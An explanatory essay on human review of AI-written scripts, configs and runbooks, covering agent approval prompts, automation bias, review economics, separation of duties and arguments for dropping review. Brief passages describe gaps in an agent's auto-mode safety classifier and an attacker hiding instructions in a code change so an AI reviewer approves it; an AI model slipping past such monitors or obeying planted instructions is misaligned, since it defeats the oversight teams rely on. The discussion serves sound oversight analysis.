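# Human review of AI-generated drafts in professional IT work, and where it fails

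## How AI drafts and human review work in IT

In human review of AI drafts, a person checks what an AI system has written before anyone relies on it. In IT departments, these drafts are mostly technical text, such as scripts, configuration changes, documentation, diagnoses of outages, and *runbooks*, the written steps that staff follow to operate or repair a system. Language models can write all of these, but some of what they write is wrong. Many organisations rely on a reviewer to catch the mistakes before they reach *production*, the live systems that users and the business depend on.

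A *draft* is AI output that has no effect until a person has checked and released it. *Accepted output* is AI output that somebody uses or runs unchanged, without checking its content. The same text can be either, depending on whether a person checks it before it takes effect.

### One request, three routes

Take an administrator whose server is running out of disk space. She asks an AI assistant for a script that clears old log files, the records that programs keep of their own activity. The core of the answer is one line:

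`find /var/log/app -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete`

This command deletes all ".log" files in a folder and its subfolders that have not changed for more than 30 days.

Suppose she reads the script first. She knows that one subfolder holds audit records the company has to keep for a year, so she adds an exclusion. Then she removes `-delete` and runs the rest, which prints the matching file names without deleting the files. This is a *dry run*, a run that shows what a command or change would do without doing it. The list looks right, so she puts `-delete` back and runs the script. Her work before that final run is *review*, a person's examination of a draft, with the power to correct or reject it before it takes effect. A colleague who reads the script the day after it ran isn't reviewing it, because it's too late to stop it. A manager who could reject the script but approves it without opening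 it isn't reviewing it either, because the manager hasn't examined it.

If she had forgotten about the audit records, their deletion would have been an *escaped error*, a mistake in a draft that review did not catch and that went into use. The *detection rate* is the share of errors in reviewed drafts that the reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds eight out of ten errors has a detection rate of 80%, and the other two go into use unless a later check, such as a test, catches them.

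Now suppose she pastes the line into her terminal and presses Enter without reading it. The same text has become accepted output. She saves a few minutes if it suits her server, but loses the audit records if it doesn't. A runbook page that someone publishes unread is also accepted output, although it may do no harm until a colleague follows it during an outage months later.

Or she may leave the whole job to an *agent*, an AI system that itself carries out a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands. The agent writes the script, runs it and reports how much space it has freed. Whether anyone sees the command beforehand depends on a setting. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because its manual is detailed. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run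 shell commands or reach the network. It then shows an *approval prompt*, a request for a person's permission to go ahead, with the command and a short description of it. The person can approve the command once, refuse it or, on many prompts, approve it and stop further prompts for similar commands. In this mode, a plain `find` search runs without a prompt, but Anthropic lists `find` with `-delete` among the commands that trigger one. Because the log command contains an asterisk, a saved permission rule cannot suppress the prompt, so the administrator will see it every time.

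An approval prompt gives her an opportunity to review the command. The command is a draft if she reads it and thinks of the audit records, but if she clicks "Yes" by reflex, she has accepted it without review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve often enough stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The broader term is *habituation*, a decline in scrutiny as a reviewer sees more output of the same kind.

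To reduce all that clicking, Anthropic offers auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, checks actions in the person's place. It blocks those that go beyond the request, target infrastructure it does not recognise, or seem to stem from hostile text that the agent has read. These checks mainly test whether the agent is overstepping, so a deletion that stays inside the folder she named but also removes the audit records could plausibly pass all of them. The manual warns users to treat auto mode "not as a replacement for review on sensitive operations". Yet in current versions, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode unless the user or the organisation has chosen another mode. Older versions started in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. So by late 2026, most people who want to see each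 command before it runs have to change a setting first.

Plan mode is a halfway arrangement in which the agent studies the problem and proposes changes without editing any source files, and the person approves the plan before the edits begin. She can then ask to approve each edit separately or let the agent carry on in auto mode. If she picks auto mode, she has reviewed only a description of the changes. For example, "Delete application logs older than 30 days" is a sensible plan, but it doesn't mention the audit records.

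### What AI tools can draft by late 2026

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) traces a progression from code completion to chat assistants to coding agents. Completion tools suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Chat assistants wrote whole functions and short scripts, which a person then had to copy over, run and fix. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an agent as a language model in a loop. The model can read and write files, run commands and tests, and look things up, and it repeats this until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition.

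The loop is the main reason drafts have grown. A model that sees only the current file can offer a fragment, but one that can search the whole code base, run the tests and fix its own failures can produce a finished change across many files. It can do the same for server configuration or runbooks. Monperrus illustrates the improvement with results from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. An early system based on GPT-4 resolved about 1.7% of the tasks, and the best agents now resolve more than 80%. Yang and colleagues write that, as a result, developers are spending more time reviewing code than writing it. Reviewers who used to check one line whose effect they could picture now check hundreds of lines that they did not write and may never have needed to understand.

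### The checks IT already had

Review in IT predates AI-generated drafts. Programmers have long kept shared code in version control systems, which record every change and who made it. To change the code, a programmer opens a *pull request*, which shows the proposed change to others for review before someone merges it into the shared version. Reviewers see which lines have changed and comment on them, and the author revises until they approve. Many operations teams also keep scripts and server configuration in version control, so they can review changes the same way.

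Automated tests usually run alongside human review. A test feeds known input to the code and compares the result with the expected one. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that at Google, style checks and related tests run before a change goes in, and a developer has to explicitly override a failure to proceed.

Changes to production often need a further approval. An engineer writes down what will change and when, what could go wrong, and how to reverse the change, and someone responsible for the service approves or rejects the plan. This approver tends to judge the timing and the risk and may never open the script itself, so their approval is weak evidence that anyone has read the script.

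The last protection is the ability to undo a change. A team can restore the previous version of a configuration file in a minute or two, but it can recover deleted logs only if somebody made a backup. Commands typed into a terminal often go through no pull request or tests, so an administrator's own reading of a one-off script may be the only check before it permanently deletes the logs.

### From inspections to lighter reviews

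Formal code review goes back to Michael Fagan, an IBM engineer who came to software from hardware, where an error in a manufactured chip meant scrapping the parts. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalls that engineers who studied hardware designs after exhaustive testing still found many defects, and that colleagues ridiculed him when he tried the same thing on programs. He published the method in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. It needed about four people, with the fixed roles of moderator, designer, coder and tester. They prepared alone and then met for no more than two hours at a time, because most teams found fewer errors after that. They went through roughly 150 lines of systems code an hour, looking only for errors and leaving the repairs for later. Fagan put the cost of fixing an error early at between a tenth and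 a hundredth of the cost of fixing it late. In one program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82% of all the errors discovered up to six months into use, a figure that excludes errors nobody discovered. Fagan's teams also inspected user documentation, because a bad manual can lead users into mistakes as serious as those in the program.

Few organisations could sustain so many meetings. Open-source projects reviewed changes by email, then with web-based tools, and later through pull requests. Sadowski and colleagues analysed about nine million reviewed changes at Google and found a median of one reviewer and 24 modified lines, with the whole process usually finished in less than four hours. Instead of four people meeting to review code, one person now read a small change on screen between other tasks.

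Code review has purposes besides finding errors. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study at Microsoft, surveyed 873 programmers, of whom 44% gave finding defects as their first reason for review. But only 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers sorted concerned defects, and twice as many suggested tidier or more readable code. Programmers and managers also valued review because it spread knowledge of the system and kept the team aware of changes. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review chiefly to make developers write code that others could understand, and that it also helped ensure that more than one person knew each part.

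Review also establishes who is responsible for a change. Google requires an owner of the code to approve each change, so every change has a named approver with the authority to accept it. Even Monperrus, who would hand most review to agents, keeps human approval for regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable.

An AI draft upsets this arrangement because the reviewer has no human author to question. The programmers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said that the hardest part of review was understanding the change and the reason for it, and they often walked over to ask the author. Our administrator knows why she wanted the script, but no colleague chose the folder or the 30-day limit, so she can't ask one why. If she asks the AI, she has to check its explanation too. In ordinary code review, the author already understands the change and the reviewer becomes the second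 person who does. Here the administrator has to be the first, and if she only skims the script, nobody understands it.

### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Such checks can fail because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and overlook evidence against it. Psychologists named this bias long before language models existed, and much of the early work concerned aircraft cockpits. A person may follow bad advice, as the administrator would if she ran the deletion even though her dry run had turned up audit files. Or a person may miss a problem because the system did not raise it, as when an AI diagnosis attributes a fault to the network and nobody looks at the failing disk. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treat this bias together with complacency, the poor monitoring that sets in when other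 tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do in a busy IT department.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial plants where machines had taken over routine control and people stayed on to watch them and step in when something failed. Designers automate the work because they think the machine does it better, then ask a person to judge whether the machine is doing it properly. That person loses the skill to judge, since skill fades without practice. Bainbridge worried that the plants of the time were relying on the experience of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Similarly, an administrator learns where clean-up scripts go wrong by writing them, and may not learn this by only approving them. In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues found the same ironies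 in place, along with new ones in cloud computing, where cheap resources can lead to less dependable systems when developers bypass company procedures.

Part of Bainbridge's argument applies less to drafts than to control rooms. She thought an operator could not check a fast computer's decisions as it made them, but a reviewer can leave a draft until the next day. An approval prompt is closer to her case, because the agent has stopped and the person is holding up its work. She suggested that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if those are not the most efficient.

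## The case for checking every draft

Supporters of human review argue that it is worthwhile even if reviewers miss some errors, because reading a draft takes minutes, while an error that goes into use can take days to fix. "If you skip review, you don't eliminate work - you defer it," writes the software engineer Osmani (2026) in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*. He treats AI-generated code as a helpful draft that people still have to verify, and he wants every pull request to include evidence that it works, such as test results, logs or screenshots. He accepts that programmers working alone may read only the key parts and rely on automated tests, provided they also test the product by hand. In a team, he expects a person to sign off. If the code handles logins, payments, passwords or input from strangers, he wants a person to consider how an attacker might abuse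 it before anyone merges it.

McClune (2026) similarly argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that oversight in general "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". Whether review does so depends on a short calculation with a few quantities.

### How many errors review removes

Suppose a team produces N drafts in a month and a fraction p of them contain an error. For simplicity, no draft contains more than one. If nobody reads any of them, N·p errors go into use. Now suppose the team reviews a share r of the drafts, choosing them without knowing which are wrong. Those drafts contain N·p·r of the errors. Reviewers with a detection rate of d find N·p·r·d of them, and the rest escape:

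escaped errors = N·p − N·p·r·d = N·p·(1 − r·d)

This total includes errors in drafts that nobody read. The table uses invented figures, with 200 drafts and an error in one out of ten (p = 0.10).

| Share reviewed (r) | Detection rate (d) | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 20 |
| Half | 0.6 | 6 | 14 |
| All | 0.6 | 12 | 8 |
| All | 0.3 | 6 | 14 |

Reviewing every draft instead of none cuts escaped errors from 20 to 8, even though reviewers miss four errors in ten. But the share of errors caught is r·d, the fraction of drafts reviewed times the detection rate, so a team that reads every draft at half the detection rate does no better than one that reads half the drafts properly. A rule that someone must check every draft therefore helps only as long as people keep reading carefully.

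The team could also do better than the formula predicts by choosing the right drafts to review. If it can pick out the riskier half, and that half contains 15 of the 20 errors, reviewing only that half catches nine errors and leaves 11. The argument for reading every draft is that people often can't tell which are risky without reading them. For example, most people would rank a draft for "Clear out old log files" near the bottom for risk before reading it.

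The value of p depends heavily on what counts as an error. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) cites an analysis by CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, of 470 open-source pull requests. CodeRabbit found an average of 10.83 issues per AI-generated pull request and 6.45 per human one. Those issues include faulty logic and security holes, but also code that is merely hard to maintain. The formula still works if p stands for the average number of errors per draft, which can be above one. These figures are for code, though, and a runbook or a configuration change may have a very different error rate.

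### Why the same error costs more later

When the administrator spots the audit folder in her draft, she is already looking at the faulty line and nothing depends on it yet, so she only has to add an exclusion.

An error takes more work to fix once a draft has been accepted. If she runs the script unread, someone will have to notice that records are missing, which might not happen until an auditor asks for them, and then trace the loss to the clean-up script among everything else that has changed on the server since. The team will have to recover the files, if it has a backup, and explain the gap to whoever needed them. Someone will still have to make the same edit to the script.

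Fagan's estimate that an early fix costs between a tenth and a hundredth as much as a late one came from 1970s programs. The gap is probably smaller today where a team can undo the change, but it's still as large for deleted data or a leaked password.

### When a review pays for itself

Let c be the cost of one review and H the harm that an escaped error does, over and above the cost of fixing it in the draft. A review finds an error with probability p·d, so it saves p·d·H on average. It pays for itself when

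c < p·d·H

With the figures above, p·d is 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06, so about one review in 17 catches an error. If a review takes 15 minutes and the reviewer's time costs $80 an hour, each review costs $20 and the team spends about $333 for every error it catches. Reviewing then pays if the average escaped error would do more than that much harm.

The best argument for reading dull drafts as well as alarming ones is that a few errors can account for most of the average harm. If 19 out of 20 errors do $20 of harm each and the twentieth does $10,000, the average is $519, so each $20 review saves about $31. Yet nearly every error the reviewers find will be trivial, and they could easily conclude that they are wasting their time.

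This argument also has limits. If an error on an internal help page would cause $50 of confusion, a $20 review saves only $3 on average. The threshold also rises as models improve. If only one draft in a hundred contains an error, H has to exceed $3,333 for the same review to be worth its cost. An error in a script that deletes production data could easily exceed that, but errors in much of a team's routine output would not. So the case for checking *every* draft is strongest where errors are common, or where nobody can tell in advance which drafts could do serious damage.

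### Who pays for the review

The $20 is somebody's working time, and often not that of the person who asked for the draft. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) reported a survey of 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. The researchers recruited people from projects where coding agents had already submitted changes, from other established open-source projects and through LinkedIn. About 78% had reviewed at least ten such pull requests.

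A similar share, 78%, had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. One respondent said that "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour", it feels unfair and unsustainable. The author in that case has no reason to calculate whether the review is worth the money. At $80 an hour, the reviewer's c is $80 instead of $20, so the average escaped error would have to do more than $1,333 of harm to justify the review.

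Rahman and colleagues call the extra work "reviewability debt". It builds up when a change looks complete but nobody has explained its purpose, kept it to a sensible size, tested it properly or taken responsibility for it. Even correct code can add to this debt, because the reviewer still has to check that it is correct.

Most respondents set conditions for reviewing AI-written code, though they weren't against it. Two thirds wanted the code to pass its automated tests before they started, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it. Only 19% applied the same entry criteria to a change regardless of who or what wrote it. The most common reason for putting off a review, chosen by 65%, was a vague or generic AI-written description.

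The researchers also asked how willing people were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its tests. For documentation updates, 85% were likely to accept a human's change and 67% an AI's. For restructured code meant to behave as before, the figures were 52% and 20%, and for security-sensitive code they were 8% and 5%. The effect of AI authorship alone may be smaller than these gaps, because the question about AI always came after the one about people and its wording put more stress on human explanation.

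Reviewers reported all of this about themselves, and nobody timed their reviews or counted the errors they caught. Many of the respondents also came from open-source projects, where strangers can send in code, so colleagues on an operations team may treat each other better. An administrator who reads her own script does the checking herself, but the same problem could arise if she asks a colleague to check 12 pages of AI-written runbook that she has only skimmed.

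Some remedies that respondents proposed would suit operations work well. A third of the 171 people who suggested a team rule wanted evidence matched to the type of change, such as a dry run and a rollback plan for a database migration. The submitter can usually produce this evidence with the least effort, and it should help reviewers work faster and make them more likely to find a mistake.

### What the arithmetic assumes

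A reviewer can catch an error only if they can recognize it. A detection rate of 0.6 is an average over obvious mistakes and mistakes that nothing in the draft reveals. The log command doesn't show that one subfolder holds audit records, so a reviewer will probably catch the problem if they know about the folder but has almost no chance otherwise. Pete Hodgson, head of technology at the AI company Tribe AI, also told LeadDev that bugs in model output are harder to find "because everything looks so thorough and professional".

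The reviewer's mistakes also have to be independent of the model's. Suppose that half of the 20 errors in the example come from a mistaken belief that the reviewer shares, such as "this folder contains only logs". If the reviewer is just as diligent but finds only one of those ten, and six of the other ten as before, 13 errors get through instead of eight. The two can share a mistaken belief because both learned from the same outdated documentation, or because the reviewer read the model's explanation first and adopted its assumptions. A reviewer who decides, before opening the script, what it must leave alone should be better protected.

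And the reviewer has to read the draft before it takes effect, so only drafts that somebody reads in time belong in r.

The formula also leaves out some drawbacks of review. Reviewers sometimes "correct" a draft that was right, and a day's wait for review may hold up urgent work. Critics also complain of false assurance, where people take less care because they expect someone else to check. Any of these would raise the amount of harm at which a review becomes worthwhile.

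### Facts the model never had

A better model might make fewer syntax or logic errors, but it can't use a fact that nobody has given it. The one-year rule for audit records may exist only in a contract, or in the memory of the colleague who set up the server. Osmani expects human review to concentrate on such matters, including the institutional context and future plans that an AI tool lacks. Of Rahman and colleagues' respondents who explained how AI had changed their review conversations, 38% mentioned missing intent or context. One complained of having to give the tool the same unwritten knowledge "over and over again".

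Teams can reduce the reviewer's advantage by writing down what the reviewer knows, since agents can read files. Another respondent's team updates its AI instruction file whenever a review comment leads to a meaningful change in the code, which should prevent repeats of the same mistake. The advantage is unlikely to disappear, though, because somebody first has to realise that a fact matters, and that often happens only when they see a draft that ignores it. The administrator might never have thought to mention the audit folder until she saw a command that would delete its contents.

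This argument favours reviewers who know the server. An experienced programmer from another department may read the command more easily than the administrator does and still approve it. Someone who looks after the server but knows less about `find` could be a better reviewer.

### A person who answers for the result

Osmani quotes an old IBM training line, "A computer can never be held accountable", and concludes that a person must take responsibility for the work, no matter how much of it the AI did. Some open-source projects take a similar position. Rahman and colleagues cite a count in which 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub had a policy on AI contributions, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

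Naming the person who approves each draft helps in two ways. After a failure, the organisation knows whom to ask about the change and who must make sure it is fixed. Reviewers who expect to be asked also have a reason to read carefully beforehand. This second benefit is less certain, because naming reviewers doesn't give them more time or a better understanding of the draft. If 30 changes are waiting and the manager wants them out by five o'clock, the reviewer may approve them without checking them properly. Accountability supports the case for review only if the reviewer has the authority to reject a draft and enough time to decide whether to do so.

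Osmani also asks how the engineer on call will debug a piece of code at two in the morning if nobody on the team can explain why it works. When a team reviews its drafts, at least one person has seen each change and thought about what it does. That may cut an hour off the next outage even if the review found no errors, so the break-even rule undervalues this benefit.

Reading a script gives a reviewer less practice than writing one, so review probably slows the loss of skill that Bainbridge worried about but doesn't stop it. Reviewers learn more if they have to explain the draft to someone else, or predict what it will do and then run it on a test server, than if they only have to click "Approve".

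### Separation of duties

Many organisations already require a second person to approve changes to important systems, for reasons that predate AI. Under *separation of duties*, the person who requests or makes a change can't approve it. *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, STIG Viewer's reproduction of the US standards agency's control catalogue, says the practice helps to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion", meaning that a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. The practice also catches honest mistakes as a by-product, and it supports the independence assumption because the approver has no stake in the draft being right.

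For financial firms in the EU, this separation is a legal requirement. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) says that changes, "regardless of their scale, carry inherent risks", and requires firms to keep the people who approve a change independent of those who request and implement it. The rule covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings, although some firms follow a simplified regime. Firms must also plan how to abort or reverse a change that goes wrong. In an emergency they may make the change first and approve it afterwards, with safeguards. That is sensible during an outage, but such a change doesn't count towards r.

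If an administrator asks an AI agent for a script and then approves it, a second party may not have checked it. GitHub, for example, in effect treats the person who instructs Copilot, its coding agent, as an author. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, people who ask Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but their approval doesn't count towards the number the project requires, so somebody else has to approve it too.

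More recently, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can let approval by Copilot's AI reviewer count towards the required number of approvals. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If a project requires only one approval, turning the option on could let a change go in without a second person reading it. A bank that did so would presumably have to satisfy its supervisor that the AI reviewer was independent of whoever requested the change.

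Even with two people, separation of duties guarantees only that someone else has approved the change, not that they have opened the script.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes human oversight compulsory for the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to keep in mind that they may trust its answers too readily, a tendency the law calls automation bias.

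This requirement is modest, since people can know about automation bias and still fall for it. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't generally require a person to check each output. It comes closest to that for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a list, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

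As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. Guides written before the amendment may still list August 2026.

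Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, not ordinary IT work. In May, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to help organisations tell which systems are high-risk. Its examples for digital infrastructure include AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, which is high-risk because it directly protects people and equipment. AI that manages trouble tickets, optimises a network or helps staff use a maintenance guide has no direct safety function. An administrator who asks AI for a log script, or a team that drafts its runbooks with AI, therefore has no duty under Article 14 to check the result.

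## The case against human review as the main safeguard

Critics of routine human review agree that errors cost more once the work is in use, but doubt that a person reading AI drafts will find enough of them. In June 2026, Monperrus, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argued that teams should stop requiring people to review code and let agents check it instead. He relied on earlier research and ran no new experiment. In his view, agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, while human review of agent-written code gives no real assurance and can't keep pace. He concluded that requiring human review now costs more than it is worth.

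### Whether agents can serve every purpose of review

Monperrus takes the purposes of review from Bacchelli and Bird: finding defects, keeping to a common style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. He argues that an agent can use more information to find defects than a human reviewer, who mostly sees the lines that changed. The agent can load the whole file, its tests, the history of each function and the documentation, then trace a value through the program. If it finds a defect, it can write a fix and rerun the tests without waiting for anyone.

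The claim is easiest to accept for style, since automatic formatters already handle most layout and agents can do the same for names and common idioms. For defects, Monperrus relies partly on studies of AI reviewers from 2022 and 2023 and partly on SWE-bench. But SWE-bench gives an agent a described problem to fix, whereas a reviewer has to find problems nobody has described. Agents have improved a great deal since those studies, so the claim now depends on how well current AI reviewers do on real changes.

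Monperrus concedes that a language model may approve a faulty change without showing any doubt, so he suggests running several agents, perhaps built on different models, and requiring them to agree. He also concedes that a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, so he would have models specialised in cybersecurity sign off on the security of a change. An attacker could also hide instructions in a change to make the reviewing agent approve it, and he says nobody has a complete defence against this.

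Monperrus is less convincing on how a team would keep up its knowledge of the code. Agents can write an explanation of every change, which he considers more reliable than a busy colleague's comments, but a team learns nothing from explanations that nobody reads. With human review, at least one person had to look at the change. Monperrus lists team awareness among the purposes of review but never explains separately how agents would provide it. He accepts that colleagues would talk less about the code, and proposes pair programming and mentoring to make up for it. Both take staff time, so they would use up some of the savings.

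### Whether a person's approval gives any assurance

Monperrus's second claim is the most relevant here because it concerns people checking what AI writes. A language model can produce hundreds of plausible lines with an error that shows up only when someone runs the full tests or traces the data. The code looks right and has passed its tests, and checking it properly would take too much effort, so the reviewer approves it. Monperrus says that reviews of agent-written code become "rubber-stamps" in practice, and he cites one source for this.

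*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) is a two-page summary of a conference talk about review at Microsoft. The changes under review were written by people, years before coding agents existed. Its best-known finding is that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about making the code easier to maintain. The summary contains nothing about rubber-stamping and no measure of how often reviewers approve changes they haven't read.

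Even that figure is weaker evidence than the title suggests. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that it "says nothing about the defect detection rate". If a reviewer leaves 20 comments and three identify real defects, 15% of the comments concern defects, but the detection rate is 100% if the change contained three defects and 10% if it contained 30. A reviewer who found every bug would still score low on Microsoft's measure if they also left many comments about variable names.

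Other findings in the summary are more useful for judging AI drafts. The code's authors found only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never worked with that part of the code, but about 67% by the reviewer's third time on it. Comments also became less useful as changes grew, although the drop was noticeable only in reviews with 20 or more changed files. Agents can now change many files at once, so this partly supports Monperrus. The findings also suggest that asking for smaller changes and sending them to people who know the system would be an easier remedy than abolishing review.

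Czerwonka and colleagues asked whether every change needs the same amount of review. They wanted teams to apply review "with more precision", not abolish it. Monperrus may still be right that people rubber-stamp AI code, but research on automation bias and habituation would be better evidence for that than this paper.

Monperrus's argument about pace doesn't depend on reviewers being careless. Czerwonka and colleagues report that developers spend an average of six hours a week on review. At that rate, a team of five has 30 hours a week, enough to review 120 drafts at 15 minutes each. If agents raise the team's output to 200 drafts a week, either the backlog grows by 80 drafts a week, the time per draft falls to nine minutes, or everyone reviews for ten hours instead of six. Ten hours may be reasonable for people who no longer write much code, so Monperrus is wrong to treat review capacity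 as fixed. But at 1,000 drafts a week, each person would have to review for 50 hours. A team with that much output has to slow its agents down or leave some drafts unread.

### Whether the cost exceeds the benefit

Monperrus estimates that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and says that feedback routinely takes more than a day. The wait varies a lot between companies. Czerwonka and colleagues reported a median of about 24 hours to collect all the approvals at Microsoft, while Sadowski and colleagues found that the whole review process at Google usually took less than four hours. So a team with slow reviews could shorten the wait a good deal without giving up review.

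On the benefit side, he argues that as agents catch more errors, fewer remain for a person to find. The break-even rule for review, c < p·d·H, can include this. If automated checks run first and catch a fraction a of the errors, the rule becomes

c < p·(1 − a)·d·H

In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, a review costs $20 and one draft in ten contains an error. If automated checks catch 70% of the errors, three drafts in a hundred still contain one. If the remaining errors are harder to spot, so that the reviewer's chance of catching one, d, drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the reviewer catches an error in about one review out of 83. The review is then worth its cost only if an escaped error would do more than $1,667 of harm on average, compared with $333 without the automated checks.

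But the detection rate might not drop. If agents remove the logic errors and leave those that depend on unwritten facts, such as the audit folder among the administrator's logs, a reviewer who knows those facts could still find 60% of the remaining errors. The threshold would then be $1,111. In both cases, Monperrus's claim holds for a change with little at stake but fails for a script that could destroy a customer database, unless the automated checks are close to perfect.

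He also calls agent reviews "deterministic", meaning that the same input always gives the same result. That's true of most ordinary tests, but *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, lists non-determinism among the reasons programmers distrust code from language models. An AI reviewer might pass a change on one run and reject it on the next.

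### Programmers who no longer read the code

Some programmers have gone further than Monperrus proposes. Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on writing readable code, posted on 23 July 2026 that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents" (quoted in Seemann, 2026, *Releasing AI-generated software*). He said this was the only way to take advantage of their productivity. Instead, he surrounded the agents with "extreme constraints", including several kinds of test, quality metrics and mutation testing.

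In mutation testing, a tool makes small deliberate changes to the code and reruns the tests. If they still pass, they weren't checking that part of the code properly. Mutation testing can therefore expose gaps that are hidden by test coverage, another measure on Martin's list, which records how much of the code the tests run, whether or not they check the result. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) describes a flaw in the Arkis protocol that would have let attackers drain its funds. Coverage figures had not revealed the flaw, and the security firm found it through mutation testing.

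But mutation testing only changes code that already exists. The administrator's script has no line that protects the audit folder, so the tool has nothing there to change. Tests that never mention audit records could pass every mutation check while the script deletes those records.

Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes Martin as trusting, "within limits, the output of a properly constrained AI", much as he trusts compiled programs without inspecting them. The comparison is weak where the request is vague, because a compiler receives a complete program in a language with exact rules, while an agent often receives a sentence or two of English and has to decide the rest.

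The programmer Bouchery (2026), in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, accepts this difficulty and tries to solve it with a detailed specification. He writes that an agent without one "fills every gap in the specification by guessing", as an outside contractor new to the business would. Before any coding starts, his agent turns the specification into plain-language test cases and looks for as many unusual situations as it can. It later compiles these cases into a script that queries the finished application directly, so no language model decides whether a test has passed. Bouchery admits that the verdict is "only as good as the test". He also keeps the code readable in case someone needs to read it.

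Bouchery's method still relies on human knowledge, but at an earlier stage, because someone has to put the one-year rule for audit records into the specification. The method could work well for an application that a team will maintain for years. But for a 20-line script that an administrator needs this afternoon, writing the specification and tests might take longer than reading the script.

Martin revised his approach within weeks. In August, according to *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026), he was using agents in a loop to diagnose problems, fix them, audit the fixes and repair whatever the audit found. He described this as hard, focused work, "even though I barely look at the code". By mid-September he had concluded that the agents had improved so much that "the need for my harness" (the system of constraints around an agent) "was obviated". He was giving up these constraints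 without going back to reading code, although in July he had attributed his "very high confidence" to them. Fowler (2026), who quotes the September post in *Fragments: September 16*, found Martin's reports on the project "frustratingly light on detail". Without error counts from before and after, outsiders can't tell whether dropping the constraints made his software worse.

In *Fragments: October 4* (2026), Fowler discusses the programmer Geoffrey Huntley, who no longer thinks the goal should be code that people can understand. Huntley gives the example of a model that explains a function in Haskell, a programming language many developers find difficult, by translating it into the more familiar Python. Fowler points out that the person still reads code, just not in the form the computer stores. The translation might help reviewers, but it is also AI output, and a mistake in it could hide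 a mistake in the original.

### What a team can know, and who is liable

Mark Seemann, a programmer who writes about software design, used Martin's July post to ask how anyone can know that unread code works. He had been more sceptical in March, when he wrote in *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026) that he wouldn't use unsupervised agents for anything important, and that having language models also do the testing doesn't solve the problem.

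By October, Seemann had moved some way towards Martin. He argues that programmers misread their own code and that even systematic reviews miss defects. People who write the tests first can still overlook an important case, and may never find out. He therefore thinks critics shouldn't demand perfection from AI, which, like self-driving cars, only has to do better than people. He sees "no inherent barrier" to producing software entirely with language models, though he doesn't say that AI already does better than people.

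The case against human review is a fair answer to anyone who treats reading a draft as proof that it is correct. It doesn't show that teams should stop reading drafts, because a reader and a test can each catch errors that the other misses. A team that drops either one needs some evidence that the other catches enough errors on its own.

Seemann worries more about liability. Even if unread AI code had fewer defects than human code, some defects would still reach users. He distinguishes correctable errors, such as a wrong discount or a misaligned button, from those that do serious harm, such as a radiation machine giving a patient a fatal dose. He expects that after a serious error, the organisation or a court would look for a responsible person. Whoever signed off the release would be an obvious candidate, and saying that the AI wrote the code would be a poor defence.

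His example in the March post is James Robert Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison for his part in the company's emissions scandal. The case shows that a court can punish an individual engineer for what a company did. It is much weaker evidence about honest mistakes, because Volkswagen deliberately designed software to cheat emissions tests. A programmer who released a harmful bug without reading the code would be in a different legal position, and the outcome would depend on the country and the contract.

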